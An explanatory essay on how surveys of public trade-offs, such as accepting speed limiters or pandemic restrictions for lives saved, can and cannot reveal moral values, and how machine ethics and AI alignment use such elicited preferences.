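# What the public's stated trade-offs reveal about moral values, and their use in machine ethics

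## Values, valuations and why designers of machines ask the public

Value elicitation covers any procedure for finding out which values people hold and how they rank them. Engineers and ethicists who work on self-driving cars, military drones and other autonomous systems use it to learn how a machine should act when two goods conflict. Often they run a survey in which respondents choose between outcomes, for example whether to accept less freedom for more safety. From these choices, the researchers work out how much of one good the public would give up for the other. What the answers measure is less clear. Someone who picks the safer outcome may be acting on a moral conviction about human life, but may also be following a belief about harms and benefits or a habit of caution, or responding to the wording of the question.

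### The speed limiter

Suppose researchers tell a sample of drivers that a device to stop cars speeding would prevent 500 deaths a year, and ask whether every new car should have one. Sixty per cent say yes. These figures are invented, but the device, called intelligent speed assistance (ISA), exists. It looks up the local speed limit and, depending on the model, warns the driver, stiffens the accelerator pedal or restricts the engine's power. RoadSafe's *ISA essential for EU vehicle safety standards* estimates that ISA will eventually reduce European road deaths by 20%.

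A designer can learn from the 60 per cent only that most of the sample, having read that sentence, preferred a world with the device to one without it. Some of them may think that life matters more than the freedom to drive fast. Others never speed and so give up nothing, or expect cheaper insurance, or have reckless neighbours in mind. The reasons for saying no are just as mixed, since a driver who doubts the figure of 500 can value life as highly as anyone.

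Real surveys on the same device give very different levels of support. The pollster More in Common found that 68% of British respondents favoured stricter car safety standards, according to Business Motoring's *Two-thirds support stricter car safety standards* (2025). The question, given more fully in Highways News' *British public backs further policies to make roads safer, new research shows*, covered both speed assistance and automatic emergency braking, so people who liked the braking but not the speed assistance had to give one answer for both. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed 1,802 drivers. Its *Most drivers would be OK with anti-speeding tech in vehicles, survey shows* (2024) reports that 52% of those asked about a true limiter found it acceptable.

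In *Car drivers’ preferences for ISA policy measures*, Molin and van den Bos (2014) asked 180 car drivers in the Netherlands which measures politicians should take. From the answers they predicted that 68.8% would support a compulsory speed limiter for speed offenders, and that 16.5% would support the same limiter for all drivers. The sample was small and came mostly through one author's personal network, so neither figure describes the Dutch public. But both figures come from the same people and concern the same device, and a designer who saw only one of them would reach the opposite conclusion about whether drivers put safety above freedom from a designer who saw only the other. The gap could reflect a belief that people who break the rules forfeit some liberty, or self-interest, or concern about money, because respondents read that a limiter cost 250 to 300 euros and that the compulsory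 version came without a subsidy.

### Valuations, preferences and values

A *stated valuation* is what a person says an outcome is worth, by choosing, ranking, rating or naming a price in a hypothetical case. Each yes to the limiter is a stated valuation. A *preference* is the ordering behind the valuation, here ranking the road with limiters above the road without, and neither one includes the respondent's reasons.

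A *moral value* is something a person holds to matter morally, such as liberty, life or equality, and offers as a reason for choices. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) defines a value in general as a state of affairs that people believe to be good and therefore take into account when they decide. On this account, people use values to rank options. Someone who valued only life would rank the compulsory limiter first, and someone who valued only liberty would rank it last. Most people value both and look for a compromise. Swoboda and Lauwaert describe a politician who cares about a forest and about jobs, and who approves a chemical plant on condition that it filters its waste water and replants trees. A similar compromise for drivers might be a limiter that acts only well above the speed limit. *ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2025), a journal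 article on the IIHS survey, reports that between a quarter and a third of respondents accepted a device that steps in at 1 to 2 miles per hour over the limit, while majorities accepted one that steps in at 10. It is difficult to infer people's values from such a compromise, because quite different mixtures of values lead to it.

*Cost-benefit reasoning* means choosing by adding up expected gains and losses, each with a weight. A driver who reasons this way about the limiter weighs lives saved and fines avoided against minutes lost. The American data show some of this reasoning, since around 70% of drivers would want the device in their next car if their insurer lowered the premium in return for evidence that they did not speed. Moral values can be included as weights, so they overlap with cost-benefit reasoning. They differ from it when a driver thinks that nobody else has any business controlling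 the pedal, however many lives were at stake. They also differ when people weigh equal losses unequally. Huang (2020) starts from an earlier survey in which deaths caused by software bugs in self-driving cars counted about four times as much as deaths caused by conventional cars. Respondents who considered only the number of deaths would have given both the same weight, but the result doesn't show whether the extra weight comes from a moral objection to being killed by a machine or from fear of an unfamiliar risk.

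People value something *intrinsically* when they value it for itself, and *instrumentally* when they value it for what they believe it will bring about. Two drivers might both answer "no" when a survey asks whether they would accept a speed limiter, but for different reasons. One wants to be free to go faster because it gets her home sooner, and she would drop her objection if she learned that the limiter adds no time to the trip. The other wants to be the one who decides, so the same information would not change his mind. The difference matters to an engineer, who can meet the first objection with better traffic management but the second only with an override switch.

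Finally, a *stated preference* is one that researchers infer from answers to hypothetical questions, and a *revealed preference* is one they infer from actual behaviour. For the limiter, they would infer the revealed preference from whether drivers who have the device leave it switched on. The two kinds of preference can differ. About half of the American drivers asked about a limiter or a stiffened pedal expected to override it frequently. About half of US drivers also admit to having driven at least 15 miles per hour over the limit within the past month, a figure that IIHS takes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Both figures are self-reported, and a recording from the car would be better evidence. Speeders who favour limiters may be sincere, since a person can speed because everyone else does and still want a rule that slows everyone down. Consistent with this, drivers in the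 survey were more willing to accept the device if most other vehicles had it.

### Machine ethics, AI alignment and decisions made in advance

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to give machines explicit moral reasoning. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, illustrate this with a content-moderation program deciding whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The program would first identify the morally relevant features: the picture shows a naked child, it documents the horrors of war, and the person pictured is still alive. It would then weigh these features, sort its options into permissible and impermissible ones, and act on a permissible one, with each step open to inspection by an outsider.

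AI alignment is the wider effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human preferences or values, by any means. Much of this work is indirect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people judge a system's outputs and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they favour, typically without any explicit representation of moral considerations. The boundary between alignment and machine ethics is not sharp. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers, found that definitions of alignment were diverse and often shallow, and described machine ethics as a closely related field. Surveys of public trade-offs are useful in both fields. A machine ethicist can write the estimated weights into a decision rule, and an alignment researcher can use the answers as training data. Baum and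 Slavkovik warn that using them as training data still involves moral choices, since somebody decides whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

Designers have to settle trade-offs in advance when no person will be making the decision at the time. A driver with an injured passenger can decide that reaching the hospital matters more than the speed limit, but a speed limiter without an override applies its manufacturer's decision on every trip. A soldier who is unsure whether a figure is a civilian can hold fire, whereas a weapon that selects its own targets applies whatever standard its makers gave it. Swoboda and Lauwaert point out that a person who stands between a program's output and its effects can make up for the program's lack of moral competence. No one is there to do this for an agent that acts without supervision. Designers cannot avoid the choice by leaving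 the question open, because a system trained to maximise a numerical reward acts on whatever balance between speed and safety that reward contains, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

How much a designer must settle in advance depends on who or what makes the decision. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, distinguishes four arrangements. A human may keep control, perhaps with the machine as a "guardian angel" that supervises the person. Regulation and infrastructure may rule out deviation, as on a smart highway that controls the vehicles on it. The machine may do its own moral reasoning, or it may choose at random. Speed assistance in Europe is currently a guardian angel, because the law requires that drivers can override every system and switch it off for the journey (ETSC, *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*). This may change, as Petrík (2026),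 in *Pípanie bola len predohra*, relays an unconfirmed report that the European Commission is considering a new generation of the device that could reduce engine power.

Designers cannot list in advance every situation a machine will meet, so a verdict on one case is of limited use to them. McKinlay and colleagues count this difficulty of anticipating situations among the main worries in the alignment literature. Designers would rather have something they can apply to new cases, such as a ranking of values or a measure of how much of one value people would give up for another. Because societies rank the same values differently, Dignum argues that designers should find out the priorities of the people affected instead of leaving their own unstated. For example, in a crash, a car designed to prioritize pleasure and comfort would tend to protect its passenger, while one designed to prioritize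 benevolence would tend to protect the pedestrian.

### Three ways of asking

A *discrete choice experiment* is a survey in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ on several features, so that researchers can estimate the weight of each feature. Schoeters, Large and colleagues (2022), in *Economic valuation of preventing fatal and serious road injuries*, surveyed 8,002 people in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands this way. Each respondent imagined a 50-kilometre motorway drive and saw eight pairs of routes. The routes differed in cost (5.50 to 10 euros), travel time (28 to 52 minutes), and the number of drivers killed (1 to 22) and seriously injured (3 to 138) on the route each year. In seven of the pairs, neither route was better on every feature, so respondents had to trade one feature against another. The eighth pair was a check in which one route was clearly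 better, and 5.6% of respondents chose the other.

The researchers systematically varied the four features and observed how people's choices shifted. They then used a statistical model to estimate a weight for each feature, which measures how strongly it pushed people towards or away from a route. Dividing one weight by another gives a *trade-off rate*, the amount of one good that a person gives up for a unit of another. Here the average respondent would pay roughly 31 cents more per trip for one fewer death per year. With 20 million trips a year on the route, that comes to about 6.2 million euros per death avoided, although no respondent directly put a price on a life. Governments use figures of this kind in cost-benefit analyses of road projects.

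Schoeters and colleagues told respondents that they were travelling alone and paying for themselves, so that the answers would reflect each person's own risk. The resulting figure of 6.2 million therefore measures something closer to prudence than to concern for others, and it would be a mistake to read it as the moral worth of a life.

A limiter survey could follow the same plan. Respondents might choose between two cards, one offering a hard limiter with 300 deaths avoided and four extra minutes on the commute, and the other a warning tone with 100 deaths avoided and no delay. From enough such choices, a researcher can infer how many avoided deaths offset the loss of control over the pedal without asking respondents that question directly.

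The American survey instead used rating scales. Drivers read statements about one version of the device and marked how far they agreed. The method is quick, and because Reagan and Cicchino randomly assigned drivers to a warning, a stiffened pedal or a limiter, they could compare reactions to the three designs. But drivers could agree with a statement without giving anything up. More than 80% wanted a display of the current speed limit, and anyone could give top marks to both safety and freedom. Such ratings show that both matter to a person, but not which one the person would give up if they conflicted.

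The third format, which economists call contingent valuation, is a direct question about willingness to pay, such as how much you would pay for a device that lowers your risk of dying on the road by a given amount. It produces a monetary figure in one step. Schoeters and colleagues report that researchers generally regard choice experiments as superior, mainly because asking indirectly reduces several kinds of bias. But asking indirectly has a drawback when the subject is moral. A respondent who takes the faster route to save eight minutes has not knowingly agreed to any exchange rate between minutes and lives, and might reject that rate if they saw it written down.

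In any question format, it matters whether people can decline to choose. A *forced choice* does not let them decline, express indifference or treat the options alike. Molin and van den Bos first made respondents pick one of three policies, a compulsory device or one of two subsidies for voluntary use, and then asked whether politicians should carry out that policy or do nothing. On average across all the groups of drivers the policies might target, respondents preferred compulsion to either subsidy, but preferred doing nothing to compulsion. Without the second question, the compulsory device would have appeared to be the public's favourite policy.

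### Why the questions are hypothetical

Economists can study revealed preferences for road safety through the prices people pay for safety options in cars. A machine that is not yet on sale has no such prices, and there is very little other behaviour to study. Even for speed limiters, evidence is only starting to accumulate, since the European requirement for all new cars dates from July 2024. To study preferences about a car that must distribute risk between its passenger and a pedestrian, researchers have to invent the situation, as they did in the Moral Machine, an online game about such dilemmas (World Economic Forum, 2018).

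Besides being necessary, invented cases have other advantages. Researchers can explain a very small risk and check that respondents have understood it, while anyone who infers values from purchases has to assume that the buyers understood the risk. Researchers can also ask about things that no individual gets to choose. Drivers do not decide whether a device becomes compulsory, so Molin and van den Bos asked them what politicians should do, reasoning that people regularly voice such opinions in letters and petitions.

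The researcher also controls the amounts. On real motorways, the death toll varies too little between routes for anyone to give up time or money to reduce it. Schoeters and colleagues therefore took only their lowest figures, one death and three serious injuries a year, from actual crash statistics, and set the higher ones at levels that would get people to trade. The drawback is that the resulting exchange rate describes choices among roads far more dangerous than those the respondents drive on.

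## What a stated trade-off can reveal in theory

To calculate their figure of 6.2 million euros per death avoided, Schoeters and colleagues needed a mathematical model of how people choose. Whether such a figure is evidence of moral values depends partly on the model and partly on what a moral value is, which is disputed.

### From choices to weights

The standard model goes back to a working paper by the economist Daniel McFadden, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Each option has a value V, which is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight:

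V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The x's are amounts, such as deaths avoided or minutes lost, and the w's are the weights that the researcher wants to find. If V settled everything, two respondents with the same weights would never disagree, and real answers are less tidy than that. The model therefore adds a random term to each option. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, describe this term as the part of a person's motivation that the researcher does not observe. With a convenient assumption about how it varies, the chance that someone chooses A over B is

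P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. When the two values are equal, the chance is 50%. If A is ahead by 1, it is 73%, and if A is ahead by 3, it is 95%.

In the imagined limiter survey, one card offers a hard limiter, with 300 deaths avoided and four extra minutes, and the other offers a warning tone, with 100 deaths avoided and no delay. If a death avoided has a weight of 0.01, a lost minute −0.2, and the loss of control over the pedal −1, the limiter is worth 3 − 0.8 − 1 = 1.2 and the tone 1.0, so about 55% of people with these weights would choose the limiter. A researcher works backwards from the percentages to find the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

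The 0.01 means nothing by itself, because utility, the economist's word for V plus the random term, has no units. Suppose a second group of drivers has weights half as large. The limiter's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, and the share choosing it falls from 55% to 52.5%. These drivers may care half as much about everything on the cards, or they may care just as much but be twice as strongly influenced by things not on the cards, such as distrust of carmakers. Hess and Train show that none of the usual models can separate this kind of difference between people from other differences in their weights. This includes latent class models, which estimate a separate set of weights for each of a few groups.

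The trade-off rates are the same in both groups. Losing control of the pedal offsets 100 avoided deaths (1 ÷ 0.01, or 0.5 ÷ 0.005), and a lost minute offsets 20. A researcher can compare these rates across groups, but cannot conclude from the raw weights that the first group cares more about life.

Hess (2026) points out in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that any feature can serve as the unit for these ratios, and compares changing the unit to measuring time in hours instead of minutes. Economists usually choose money, which needs care when the subject is moral. In one of Hess's examples, income affects how much people mind paying but not the weight they put on travel time, so the monetary value of their time changes with income. The same would happen when valuing lives in money. If two drivers care equally about road deaths, but one is richer and minds spending a euro half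 as much, she will pay twice as much per death avoided.

### Two questions that run together

Asking whether a respondent who rejects the limiter has a moral value or is doing cost-benefit reasoning combines two questions. The first is whether she values freedom for itself or for its effects. The second is whether she weighs freedom against lives or thinks it may not be restricted, however many lives that would save. Either answer to the first question is compatible with either answer to the second, as four invented drivers show.

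| | Weighs freedom against lives | Treats freedom as a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Values it for itself | "I want to decide for myself, but 50 lives would outweigh that." | "Nobody may control my pedal, however many lives it saves." |
| Values it for its effects | "The limiter will make me late, but 50 lives matter more." | "Governments misuse such powers and always have a good excuse, so never grant them." |

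The last driver cares only about consequences. She adopts an absolute rule because she doesn't trust anyone, including herself, to judge the exceptions well. A refusal to trade therefore does not prove that someone values freedom for itself. Nor does a willingness to trade prove that morality is absent, since the first driver has a moral value and will trade it.

The choice model can represent a good that people weigh against others, but it cannot represent a limit, something a person won't give up for any offer, because that would need an infinite weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions two models that can. In one, a certain good always takes priority. In the other, a person maximises some goods while keeping others within bounds. Some survey researchers instead add a penalty to options that break a taboo. If a researcher fits the ordinary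 weighted sum to someone with a limit, the estimated weight will be large but finite, and its size will depend on the largest offer in the survey.

Cost-benefit reasoning requires moral judgement. Engineers can forecast that a speed limiter will prevent 300 deaths and add four minutes to a commute, but weighing these effects against each other requires deciding how many minutes offset a death. Counting every death equally is also a moral decision, since someone might give a pedestrian's death more weight than that of the speeder who hit her. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study that simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States. For each rule, researchers recorded the total deaths, the differences in access between regions and the distance the organs travelled. They could use the results to eliminate any rule that another rule beat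 on every measure, but not to determine how many extra deaths a fairer distribution between regions would justify. They left that decision to policymakers.

The planning software in a self-driving car also needs such weights. Wang describes how, at every time step, the software picks the path with the lowest weighted sum of penalties for risk, discomfort, slow progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. The car distributes risk by these weights on every trip, but according to Wang no one claims that they represent a defensible judgement about how to distribute it.

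### Two people with the same threshold

Suppose a government proposes a device that lets the police stop any car remotely. Anna and Ben would each accept it only if it saved at least 50 lives.

Anna minds the loss of freedom in itself. To her it is as bad as 50 deaths, and she does not expect the police to abuse the device. Ben gives the loss of freedom no weight of its own. He thinks there is a 50% chance that the police will abuse the device and that abuse would cost 100 lives, so he expects to lose 0.5 × 100 = 50. For both of them,

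threshold = intrinsic weight + chance of abuse × lives lost through abuse

which comes to 50 + 0 for Anna and 0 + 50 for Ben. A choice experiment that varied only the number of lives saved would find the same trade-off rate for both.

Now parliament puts the device under the control of independent judges, and Ben becomes convinced that the chance of abuse is only 10%. His threshold falls to 0.1 × 100 = 10, while Anna's stays at 50 because she never expected abuse. If the device saves 30 lives, Ben now accepts it and Anna still rejects it. A designer who had read their identical answers as the same commitment to freedom would not have predicted that safeguards would change only Ben's mind.

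Most people's resistance probably reflects both their values and their beliefs. Clara gives freedom a weight of 25 lives and puts the chance of abuse at 25%, so she too starts at 50 lives. At a 10% chance, she drops to 35. The size of the drop indicates how much of her resistance depended on the belief. Dan treats freedom as a limit and refuses at any number of lives. If the researcher's offers stop at 40 lives, all four people refuse every time, and the researcher cannot tell them apart from the data.

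Ben's sum contains two moral judgements, even though it looks like pure cost-benefit reasoning. He counts a death caused by the police as no worse than a death on the road, and he treats an even chance of 100 deaths as exactly as bad as 50 certain ones. If he had counted deaths caused by the police double and put the chance of abuse at 25%, he would also have started at 50. At a 10% chance, he would have dropped to 20 instead of 10.

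### Preferences as all the values there are

Welfare economists, who judge policies by how far they satisfy people's preferences, would say they need only more choices from Anna and Ben. If a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, a utility function can represent them. The best-known theorem proving this is by von Neumann and Morgenstern. The economist then knows what the person wants and how much, without claiming to have measured a feeling. This position is also morally attractive, because the economist does not rank people's motives or decide for them which of their wishes deserve to count.

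The approach has spread well beyond economics. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject it as an account of human values, call its central assumption "wildly successful". Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that most of the papers never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in, and they trace this habit to the economists' theory of revealed preference.

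The welfare economist has a good answer to this example. Expected utility theory separates what people believe from what they want, so the economist can ask Anna and Ben about a device that the police are certain not to abuse. Anna will still demand 50 lives, and Ben will demand none. The difference between valuing freedom for itself and valuing it for its effects therefore shows up in preferences, if the survey includes the right comparisons.

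But a researcher has to know which comparisons to ask about. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe that the number of possible comparisons is infinite, so a researcher who wants to find out whether people value integrity must already understand it well enough to ask about cases such as honesty conflicting with kindness. They also object that people can have the same preference for different reasons. A person who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure from others, and the choice doesn't show which.

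Economists have responded to the second problem by filtering preferences. Some discard choices that people made under distorting conditions such as addiction, and others try to work out what people would prefer without their biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that economists need a standard for what counts as a distortion, and that preferences do not provide one. This seems right, though the objection matters less for forecasting than for drawing moral conclusions. We can predict how many drivers will switch off a speed limiter without knowing whether they do so from conviction or habit, but we need to know that before citing their choices as a reason to design the car one way.

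### Values as the reasons behind preferences

For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a preference is "thin" because it orders two options without saying why one is better. Values are "thick" concepts, such as honesty, health or beauty, which both describe an option and evaluate it. They propose that people decide in three stages. A person first evaluates the options under each concept that seems relevant, then tries to combine these evaluations into an overall ranking, and then acts on whatever ranking this produces. A survey answer comes from the last stage. Anna and Ben would differ at the first stage, since she evaluates the police device in terms of freedom and he evaluates it in terms of harm.

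Edelman and colleagues add that without the reasons, a moral disagreement looks like a difference in taste. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round, the rankings alone give them nothing to argue about. If they gave their reasons, they could argue about whether free speech helps people find the truth, or whether some speech threatens others' dignity. To pick out reasons of this kind, Edelman and colleagues discuss a definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. A researcher applying it would exclude "acquiring wealth" and look for what people want the wealth for.

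One advantage of this account is that reasons carry over to new cases. Someone who knows why Ben objects to the police device can predict his reaction to independent judges, which can't be predicted from his threshold of 50. The same problem arises with solar panels, an example from *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024). A household may install them to help the environment or to save money. If a government cuts its subsidy, households that want to save money will stop installing them sooner than those that want to help the environment.

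The weak point is that the reasons people give may not be what led to their choices, since people may decide by intuition and look for a justification afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some psychologists deny that reasons usually cause actions, but answer that reasons can still justify them. That may be enough for a designer who wants to know which considerations people would stand behind, but it is not enough for predicting what they will do. Defining values as non-instrumental criteria creates another problem. It would exclude Ben's objection to the device as merely instrumental, even though the objection rests on concern for the people whom the police might kill. An interviewer would have to keep asking him why until he reached that concern. Edelman and colleagues describe work on such models as still mostly theoretical.

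### Answers that people construct on the spot

Many psychologists doubt that people have a stored value for freedom that a survey could measure. They think a person who has never considered how many lives would justify a remote stop button works out an answer on the spot, from whatever comes to mind. The wording, the previous question and the numbers on the page therefore all affect the answer.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes several of the experiments behind this view. In one, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. In another, the order of the questions changed what people reported as their own values. Slovic and Tversky asked people which choice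 was rational in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments for one of the answers.

These findings are compatible with two different conclusions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct preferences, but think they do so from values and reasons, which may be more lasting than the answers. A harsher conclusion is that, for unfamiliar goods, people have only the preferences they construct when asked, and that a different questionnaire would have produced a different "value" with an equal claim to be real. Someone who has just read a question mentioning 50 deaths may settle on a threshold near 50, then consistently accept the device at 60 lives and reject it at 40. Her consistency within that sitting is no evidence that she held the threshold beforehand.

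The harsher conclusion is too strong if it is meant to apply to every stated value. A random number can shift what people will pay for chocolate, but it would be unlikely to make a committed pacifist support armed drones. People may have a firm view on whether something matters but only a vague one on how much. If so, the trade-off rate, which designers want most, would be the least reliable part of the answer.

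### Goods without a common scale

Some philosophers think two options can be *incommensurable*, meaning so different that neither is better and they are not equal either. The classic example, which Wang takes from Sartre, is a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Even with a good estimate of what he could contribute and how much she would suffer, he found neither option better.

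Slightly improving one of two options can show whether they are incommensurable or equally good. Suppose a respondent has no preference between keeping her freedom and accepting a device that saves 50 lives. If the two are equal in value, saving 51 lives should make her prefer the device. If she agrees that 51 is better than 50 but still has no preference between the device and her freedom, the options were not equal. She may have no preference anywhere between 30 and 90 lives. Dan's refusal is different because he has a clear ranking and always puts freedom first.

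A weighted sum cannot represent her preferences, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If she were forced to choose, she might pick the device more often as the number of lives rises, and the researcher would report a precise threshold of perhaps 60 lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experimental work suggesting that people do have gaps of this kind in their preferences.

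A minority of philosophers hold that choices are hard only because people do not know which option is better. Wang disagrees but does not argue the point. The machine still has to do something, so its designer needs a number whether or not the public has one. But a number from the middle of the gap does not have the public's support in the way that a clear preference does. If opinion is settled below 30 lives and above 90, a designer who picks 60 should say that the figure is partly the designer's own decision.

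### Why behaviour alone does not separate values from errors

All four accounts allow for mistakes. A respondent can misread the question, misjudge a probability or choose badly by her own standards. A researcher who wants to infer her values from her answers must therefore assume something about how she errs. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this assumption cannot be derived from her behaviour.

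Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two components. The *reward function* records how good each action is for the person in each situation, and the *planner* is everything that turns the reward function into behaviour, including biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even if the observer knew what the person would do in every situation, that behaviour would be compatible with any reward function, because one can define a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is.

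The choice model gives a concrete case. AI researchers often use a version with an extra number β in front of the difference in value, which measures how reliably people choose what is best for them. With two options, it becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

If a driver has β = 1 and a weight of +0.01 for each death avoided, reversing the sign of β and of every weight leaves all her choice probabilities the same, because the two minus signs cancel. We therefore cannot tell from her choices whether she wants to save lives and chooses fairly sensibly, or wants people to die and tends to choose what she likes least.

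The second half of the proof concerns why Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, fails to rule out the second description, which nobody would take seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both components adds almost nothing to the length, so the description of a life-hating driver is about as simple as that of a life-saving one. Some absurd descriptions are among the simplest, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. A sensible description is long because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it operates. This last step is an informal argument, not a theorem, and program length depends somewhat on the programming language.

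Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to Hume's claim that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. People often agree when they judge one another's motives and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They argue that any method of inferring people's values must include some, and suggest that researchers look for the smallest set that is enough.

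Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention, so that many apparent errors are reasonable shortcuts. This assumption rules out the driver who systematically pursues the opposite of what she wants, because no shortage of time would explain her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered ideas of this kind and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice. The proposal does not refute their result, because it relies on a normative assumption of the kind they say is necessary.

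Ordinary choice experiments also rely on such an assumption, which is that people's errors are random. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, but shared errors do not. Suppose researchers tell Ben that the chance of abuse is 10%, and he treats it as 20% because, like many people, he overestimates small probabilities. His threshold will be 20 lives. Researchers who assume he believed the 10% figure can explain only 10 of those lives, and will wrongly conclude that he gives freedom an intrinsic weight of 10 lives. A larger sample of people like Ben would make them more confident in that conclusion.

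### Six tests

Researchers have to make assumptions to interpret an answer, but they can collect six kinds of evidence that make some interpretations much less plausible than others.

The simplest thing a stated trade-off can reveal is whether people respond to amounts. If they weigh freedom against lives, more of them should accept a restriction on freedom as the number of lives it saves rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the share who accept it does not change, a trade-off rate calculated from their answers has no meaning. They may be applying a fixed moral limit, expressing general support for safety or freedom, or not reading the numbers.

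Anna and Ben differed in their *response to changed beliefs*. To test for this difference, researchers can tell a random half of respondents about a safeguard against abuse and compare the two groups' thresholds. They also need to ask whether respondents believed what they read, because someone like Ben who does not trust the judges will respond just as Anna does.

*Refusal* can reveal a limit only if the questionnaire lets respondents say that no number of lives would be enough. A forced choice would record that limit as a large weight. A separate option for respondents who cannot decide would capture the gap between 30 and 90 lives. People also refuse because they find the scenario unbelievable or resent the question, so the researcher has to ask why they refused.

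*Consistency across question formats* can help show whether people made up their answer on the spot. Someone who would give up freedom to save 50 lives when choosing between options on cards should not require 500 when asked to name a number. Agreement is more convincing when each format is given to different people, since someone who answers both may remember her first answer and repeat it.

*Stability over time* helps with that problem, because a number that happened to be on the page in March is unlikely to influence an answer in June. But prejudices and habits are also stable, and a person who changes her mind after reflection may understand her values better the second time. Edelman and colleagues similarly distinguish changes that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation.

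The last kind of evidence is *the reasons people give*. Liscio and colleagues rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do, so a person who values privacy will consider how a proposal affects privacy. If that is right, people who chose because of a value should mention it when they explain their choice. If someone supports an energy policy that experts associate with sustainability but writes only about saving money, the experts may have misjudged what the policy stands for, or the person's choice and explanation may really conflict. In such cases, Liscio and colleagues give priority to the explanation. This is reasonable when people have thought about their choice, but someone who clicked through a questionnaire in five minutes may have made up the reason as quickly as the answer.

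## Surveys that trade freedom for safety

In spring 2020, governments closed borders, told people to stay at home and began tracking infections by phone. Researchers could now ask people about losses of freedom they were living through, instead of an imaginary device like the remote stop button. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) reports about 550,000 responses from 15 countries. Most came from a short weekly survey of roughly 1,000 people per country, which ran in 13 countries until January 2021. A longer survey reached 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea, in March and April 2020.

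### Rights and health in the pandemic

For the main question, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they were "willing to sacrifice my own rights and freedoms" in such a crisis for the health and well-being of the whole society. Alsan and colleagues counted an answer of 6 or more as willing. At the start of the pandemic, 77% of respondents were willing on average, with 83% in China, about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan. An answer of 5 counted as unwilling, so a tendency in one country to choose the middle of a scale would look like attachment to freedom.

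Fewer respondents agreed when the statement named a particular liberty. Over the whole weekly survey, about 75% would sacrifice their "rights and freedoms", but only 61% would accept government control of the media, and 57% would relax privacy protections or suspend democratic procedures. These differences may not show how people rank the liberties, because each statement also included a different promised benefit. The benefit was health and well-being in the general statement, "timely and accurate decisions" by the government in the privacy statement, and uniform communication with citizens in the media statement. Someone who cares equally about privacy and the press might still agree to give up only one of them because they value the benefit offered for it more.

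Respondents to the longer survey also stated how many lives a policy would have to save, out of every 100 people in their country who would otherwise die of COVID-19, before they would support it. They answered with a slider from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Average minimum number of lives saved |
|---|---|
| Closing the border to foreigners | 43 |
| Recommending that people stay at home | 43 |
| Tracking the phones of people who tested positive | 49 |
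| Arresting people who are outside without permission | 52 |
| Tracking everyone's phones | 55 |

The order is mostly plausible, but the averages are surprisingly close together. A recommendation to stay at home takes away nobody's freedom, yet on average respondents wanted it to save 43 of every 100 lives, only 9 fewer than they wanted from a policy of arrests. Some may have left the slider near the middle. Others may have used it to show how much they liked each policy. The working-paper version, first issued by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues in 2020, describes the slider's ends as "extremely desirable policy" and "extremely undesirable policy". The averages could also combine people who answered near 0 with people who answered near 100. In any of these cases, 43 is a poor estimate of what a typical person would accept.

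The question also left the total number of deaths open, so 49 in 100 could mean a few hundred people to one respondent and many thousands to another. To check whether this mattered, Alsan and colleagues gave a separate sample both this version and one that fixed the total. The correlation between the answers was 0.76, out of a maximum of 1, so people who demanded more lives in one version tended to demand more in the other. The correlation doesn't show whether the numbers they gave were similar.

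### The effect of worry and information

People who worried more about the disease were more willing to give up rights. To find out whether worry was the cause, Alsan and colleagues showed a random half of the longer survey's respondents, except in China, several screens explaining exponential growth, the strain on hospitals and how social distancing could keep the number of patients within hospitals' capacity. By comparing the two halves, they estimate that a rise in worry of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, makes people 16 percentage points more likely to be willing to sacrifice their rights. But the screens raised worry by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, so they increased the share of people willing to do so by roughly 2 points.

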